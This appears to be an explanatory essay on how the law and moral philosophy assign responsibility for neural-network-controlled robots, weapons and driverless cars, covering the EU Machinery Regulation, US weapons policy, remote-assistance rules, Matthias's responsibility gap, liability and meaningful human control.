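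Not every neural network that moves a robot will be high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI that merely automates a task does not have a "safety function". It can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, as the failure of the network controlling any strong or fast robot would. But the high-risk category covers only products that need an outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation determines which machinery needs one.

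### What the Machinery Regulation asks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a machinery law from 2006. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment.

The regulation requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The machines must also record data about their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must be able to produce for a year. The range of movement is limited in advance, so nobody has to react quickly. The duty to keep the machine correctable is vaguer, because the regulation does not specify how soon a correction must take effect. A person could correct a robot between two tasks, but not within the half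 second that some policies take to execute an action chunk.

Where relevant, these machines also have to communicate what they will do and why. A headset display like PHIL's can show where the gripper will go next. Explaining why it will go there is much harder, because researchers can interpret only part of a policy's internal activity.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" technically, and warns that the term covers far more than many engineers might assume. The phrase suggests a robot that keeps learning while it works. If it also included networks that don't change after training, it would apply to most of the policies in current robots.

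The definition also affects which products need an outside assessment. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour among those that do. A manufacturer might avoid the assessment by combining a learned policy with a conventional safety filter and arguing that only the filter ensures safety. Assessors of the filter would at least be able to read it.

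Other requirements apply to machines in general and take human weaknesses into account. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A safety driver's job in a test car largely fits that description, although the regulation does not cover such cars. An emergency stop button may back up other protection but not replace it. Manufacturers can leave the button out if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any sooner.

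The regulation's most explicit rules on supervision cover autonomous mobile machines, such as warehouse vehicles. A remote supervisor can receive information and alerts, stop or start the machine, and send it to a safe position. But the machine must carry out the safety functions itself, even when following the supervisor's order. It must either work in an enclosed area or detect nearby people and obstacles, and a lost connection must not create a hazard. These requirements mean that no one has to prevent a collision remotely. Under a similar rule, the Waymo car in Austin would have needed its own safeguard against passing the school bus, whatever the remote agent answered.

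The requirement to inform the supervisor is harder to meet. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate picture of the machine's operation, and alerts about dangerous situations that have arisen or are about to arise. The regulation allows supervision that is not continuous and sets no limit on the number of machines per person. Someone who supervises 20 machines and looks at each for three seconds sees any one of them only once a minute, and must rely on alerts the rest of the time. These alerts are often late for robots run by neural networks.

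### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. At United Nations talks in 2018, the US government said that people could instead exercise judgment over how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

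A commander can exercise that kind of judgement hours before an attack, so human reaction time is no obstacle. The directive supports that judgement by setting limits in advance. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

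Some defensive weapons are exempt from that review, including those that protect a crewed ship or base against attacks that leave little time to respond. These weapons can select and fire at objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises, but the operator must be able to stop them before they cause unacceptable damage. This is the hardest duty in the directive to fulfil because these operators have the least time to act. In 2003, a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge a supposed missile, and shot down what was actually a friendly aircraft. If a weapon fires by itself at several missiles within seconds, the operator may only be able to turn it off after its first mistake.

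The directive is internal policy rather than a law passed by Congress, so the department can rewrite it. Its deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

### Rules for remote assistance

In the United States, most standards for people who remotely assist driverless cars are still proposals. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would introduce a bill with standards for latency, staff location and qualifications, and reporting. His office had found that each company sets its own latency limit, and that only Waymo had a substantial share of remote staff without a US driving licence. The office argues in its report that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

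These standards would probably not have prevented the remote agent's mistake about the school bus in Austin, since neither distance nor delay is likely to have caused it. All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. Requiring cars to check advice against their own sensor data would address that problem more directly than a latency limit.

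Washington, DC, is considering a limit on remote operators' workload. A revised bill from November would let the city's regulator restrict their hours, set a ratio of operators to cars, and require operators to have a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Each company could have at most 200 cars.

The number of cars per agent determines how long a sudden queue lasts. If every car asked one question at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait over 21 minutes at Waymo's February ratio of 43 cars per agent. With ten cars per agent, it would wait five minutes.

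Since July 2026, California law has required companies with driverless cars to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers spent long periods on hold with Waymo. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. One person can do this because a single command can reach every car, but the cars still need time to leave.

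Another California bill would add duties concerning remote assistants, local technicians who handle incidents, and manual override systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the March version, which would impose civil penalties for violations.

A bill in the US House of Representatives could stop states and cities from making such rules. Smart Cities Dive reports that the draft would bar them from regulating a driverless vehicle if its maker has filed a safety case with the road safety regulator NHTSA. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough. How well remote assistance was scrutinized would then depend largely on what NHTSA required in the safety case.

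### Matthias's responsibility gap

All these duties assume that somebody can control the robot well enough to answer for it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with learning machines this is sometimes false. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between different actions.
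2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. The operator is responsible for harm from normal operation, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your fault. If the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use, so no manual can fully describe it. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make some errors, and the programmer cannot remove them all beforehand.
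4. Supervision cannot always restore control. The machine may have information that the supervisor lacks, or act too fast on too many variables. In other cases, supervision is possible but too expensive.
5. For some harms, then, nobody had enough control, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

Matthias illustrates this with two Mars rovers. A technician steers the first from Earth with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, who could not see the hole in time, and society bears the loss.

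The second rover steers itself and learns. Whenever it crosses a patch of ground, it stores a picture of it with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was. When it later sees similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. This rover also falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the code was correct and the method sound, since ground that looks similar is usually similarly difficult to cross. The rover's decision depended on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was not in the original program.

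Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without a specialist. Requiring a specialist to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, because if a specialist were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. The same reasoning applies to robotaxis.

The third step is less convincing for a robot whose network stays fixed after training, because engineers can test the exact version that customers will use. They still can't predict from its weights what it will do in a new kitchen. The argument applies better to robots that keep learning at work.

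The rover is a weak example for the fourth step because a hole on Mars does not move. The rover could have stopped at unfamiliar ground and sent a picture to Earth, and engineers could have checked the route, as they did for Perseverance in 2025. Each check would have taken at least 40 minutes. If a space agency decides that this is too slow, it is choosing not to supervise the rover. A car that has to avoid a running child is a better example, because nobody can choose to give a remote supervisor more time.

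### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that companies choose to build and use these machines, and can be responsible for that choice even if they cannot predict each action. Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for what a particular elevator does.

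Much of the disagreement is about what a person needs to know to be responsible. Matthias argues that statistics are not enough, because knowing that 97% of elevators perform well does not rule out an error by the next one. But a company that deploys robots makes decisions about the whole fleet, and with enough test results it can estimate how many failures to expect each day. It does not know which robots will fail, but it knows roughly how much harm it is accepting, and it could have used fewer robots or none.

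This reply works in the case of the school bus incidents in Austin. At first, Waymo could argue that it had not foreseen the software fault behind them. By late November 2025 it knew that its cars had been passing school buses, but it still refused to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. It could not have predicted which car would pass which bus, but it knew enough and had enough control to be responsible for taking that risk.

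The reply does not cover every case. Suppose a company tests its robot thoroughly, discloses the remaining risk, and sells it because it prevents more injuries than it causes. If one of these robots then hurts someone in a way nobody foresaw, it is hard to identify a wrong decision. The responsibility gap Matthias describes may therefore exist, though it is smaller than he suggests.

### Compensation without fault

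Under strict liability, a company must compensate people for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this principle to defective products, explicitly including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. The injured person still has to show a defect, but courts can presume one if the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

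Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm they can't predict case by case. Suppose a fleet injures ten people a year and each injury costs the company €200,000. A safety filter that prevents half of the injuries saves €1 million a year, so the company profits if the filter costs less than that. Insurance weakens this incentive unless the premium depends on the robots' safety record.

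Matthias mentions insurance and taxes as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, so he could accept all of this. But his argument also concerns moral responsibility, which includes being able to explain one's intentions and being a fair target for blame. An insurance payment provides neither, which matters more when the harm is serious. Few people need someone to blame for a broken bowl, but the parents of an injured child may want an explanation or someone to blame, as well as money.

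### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons made the phrase "meaningful human control" popular in the 2010s. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system of people and machines responds to the moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
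- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in the design or use understands what the system can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the robot directly. A warehouse robot that reliably slows down near people is responding to a good reason to do so, even when no supervisor is watching. A person who approves every action may still not have meaningful control. The Patriot crew approved the shot in 2003, but the system they relied on did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly.

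Neural network policies can fail the tracking condition in ways that a supervisor may not notice. The arm that put a can of soup on the floor after someone moved the basket was repeating a stored movement and no longer responded to the basket's position. A safety filter that protects only the most critical obstacle does not respond to the reasons for protecting the others.

The difficulty with tracing is different, because nobody knows what each weight in a policy does. The condition can't be met if it requires that much understanding. A more reasonable standard is that someone knows the situations in which the robot works reliably and keeps it within them. Engineers can meet this standard for the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground and for a robot arm that picks up familiar parcels in one warehouse, but not yet for an arm that must work in any kitchen.

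The definition therefore helps designers identify robots that would leave a responsibility gap, rather than showing that someone is responsible for every harm. Designers can then change those robots or decide against using them. Matthias thinks people cannot do without learning machines because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as planetary exploration and traffic control, but this argument is much less persuasive for a robot that folds towels.

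### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, too much of the blame can also fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

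In Tempe, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down. Uber settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, however, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The outcome fits Elish's idea in one respect. Only the driver was convicted of a crime, although Uber had removed several safeguards against an inattentive driver. Accident investigators at the NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the main cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators.

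But the driver did have some control. An attentive driver would probably have had time to respond, and this driver chose to stream a television show. The driver was at fault, and Uber had made that fault more likely and more dangerous, so the case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone.

A supervisor of 20 robots might get an alarm half a second before a collision and then be blamed for not pressing the stop button. Laws can make this more likely if they require companies to appoint a supervisor but not to show that this person can act in time. A company might then hire someone mainly to satisfy the law, and that person would be the obvious one to blame.

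Courts can hold both the operator and the company responsible. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal Tesla crash to the driver and 33% to the company. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system and had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal.
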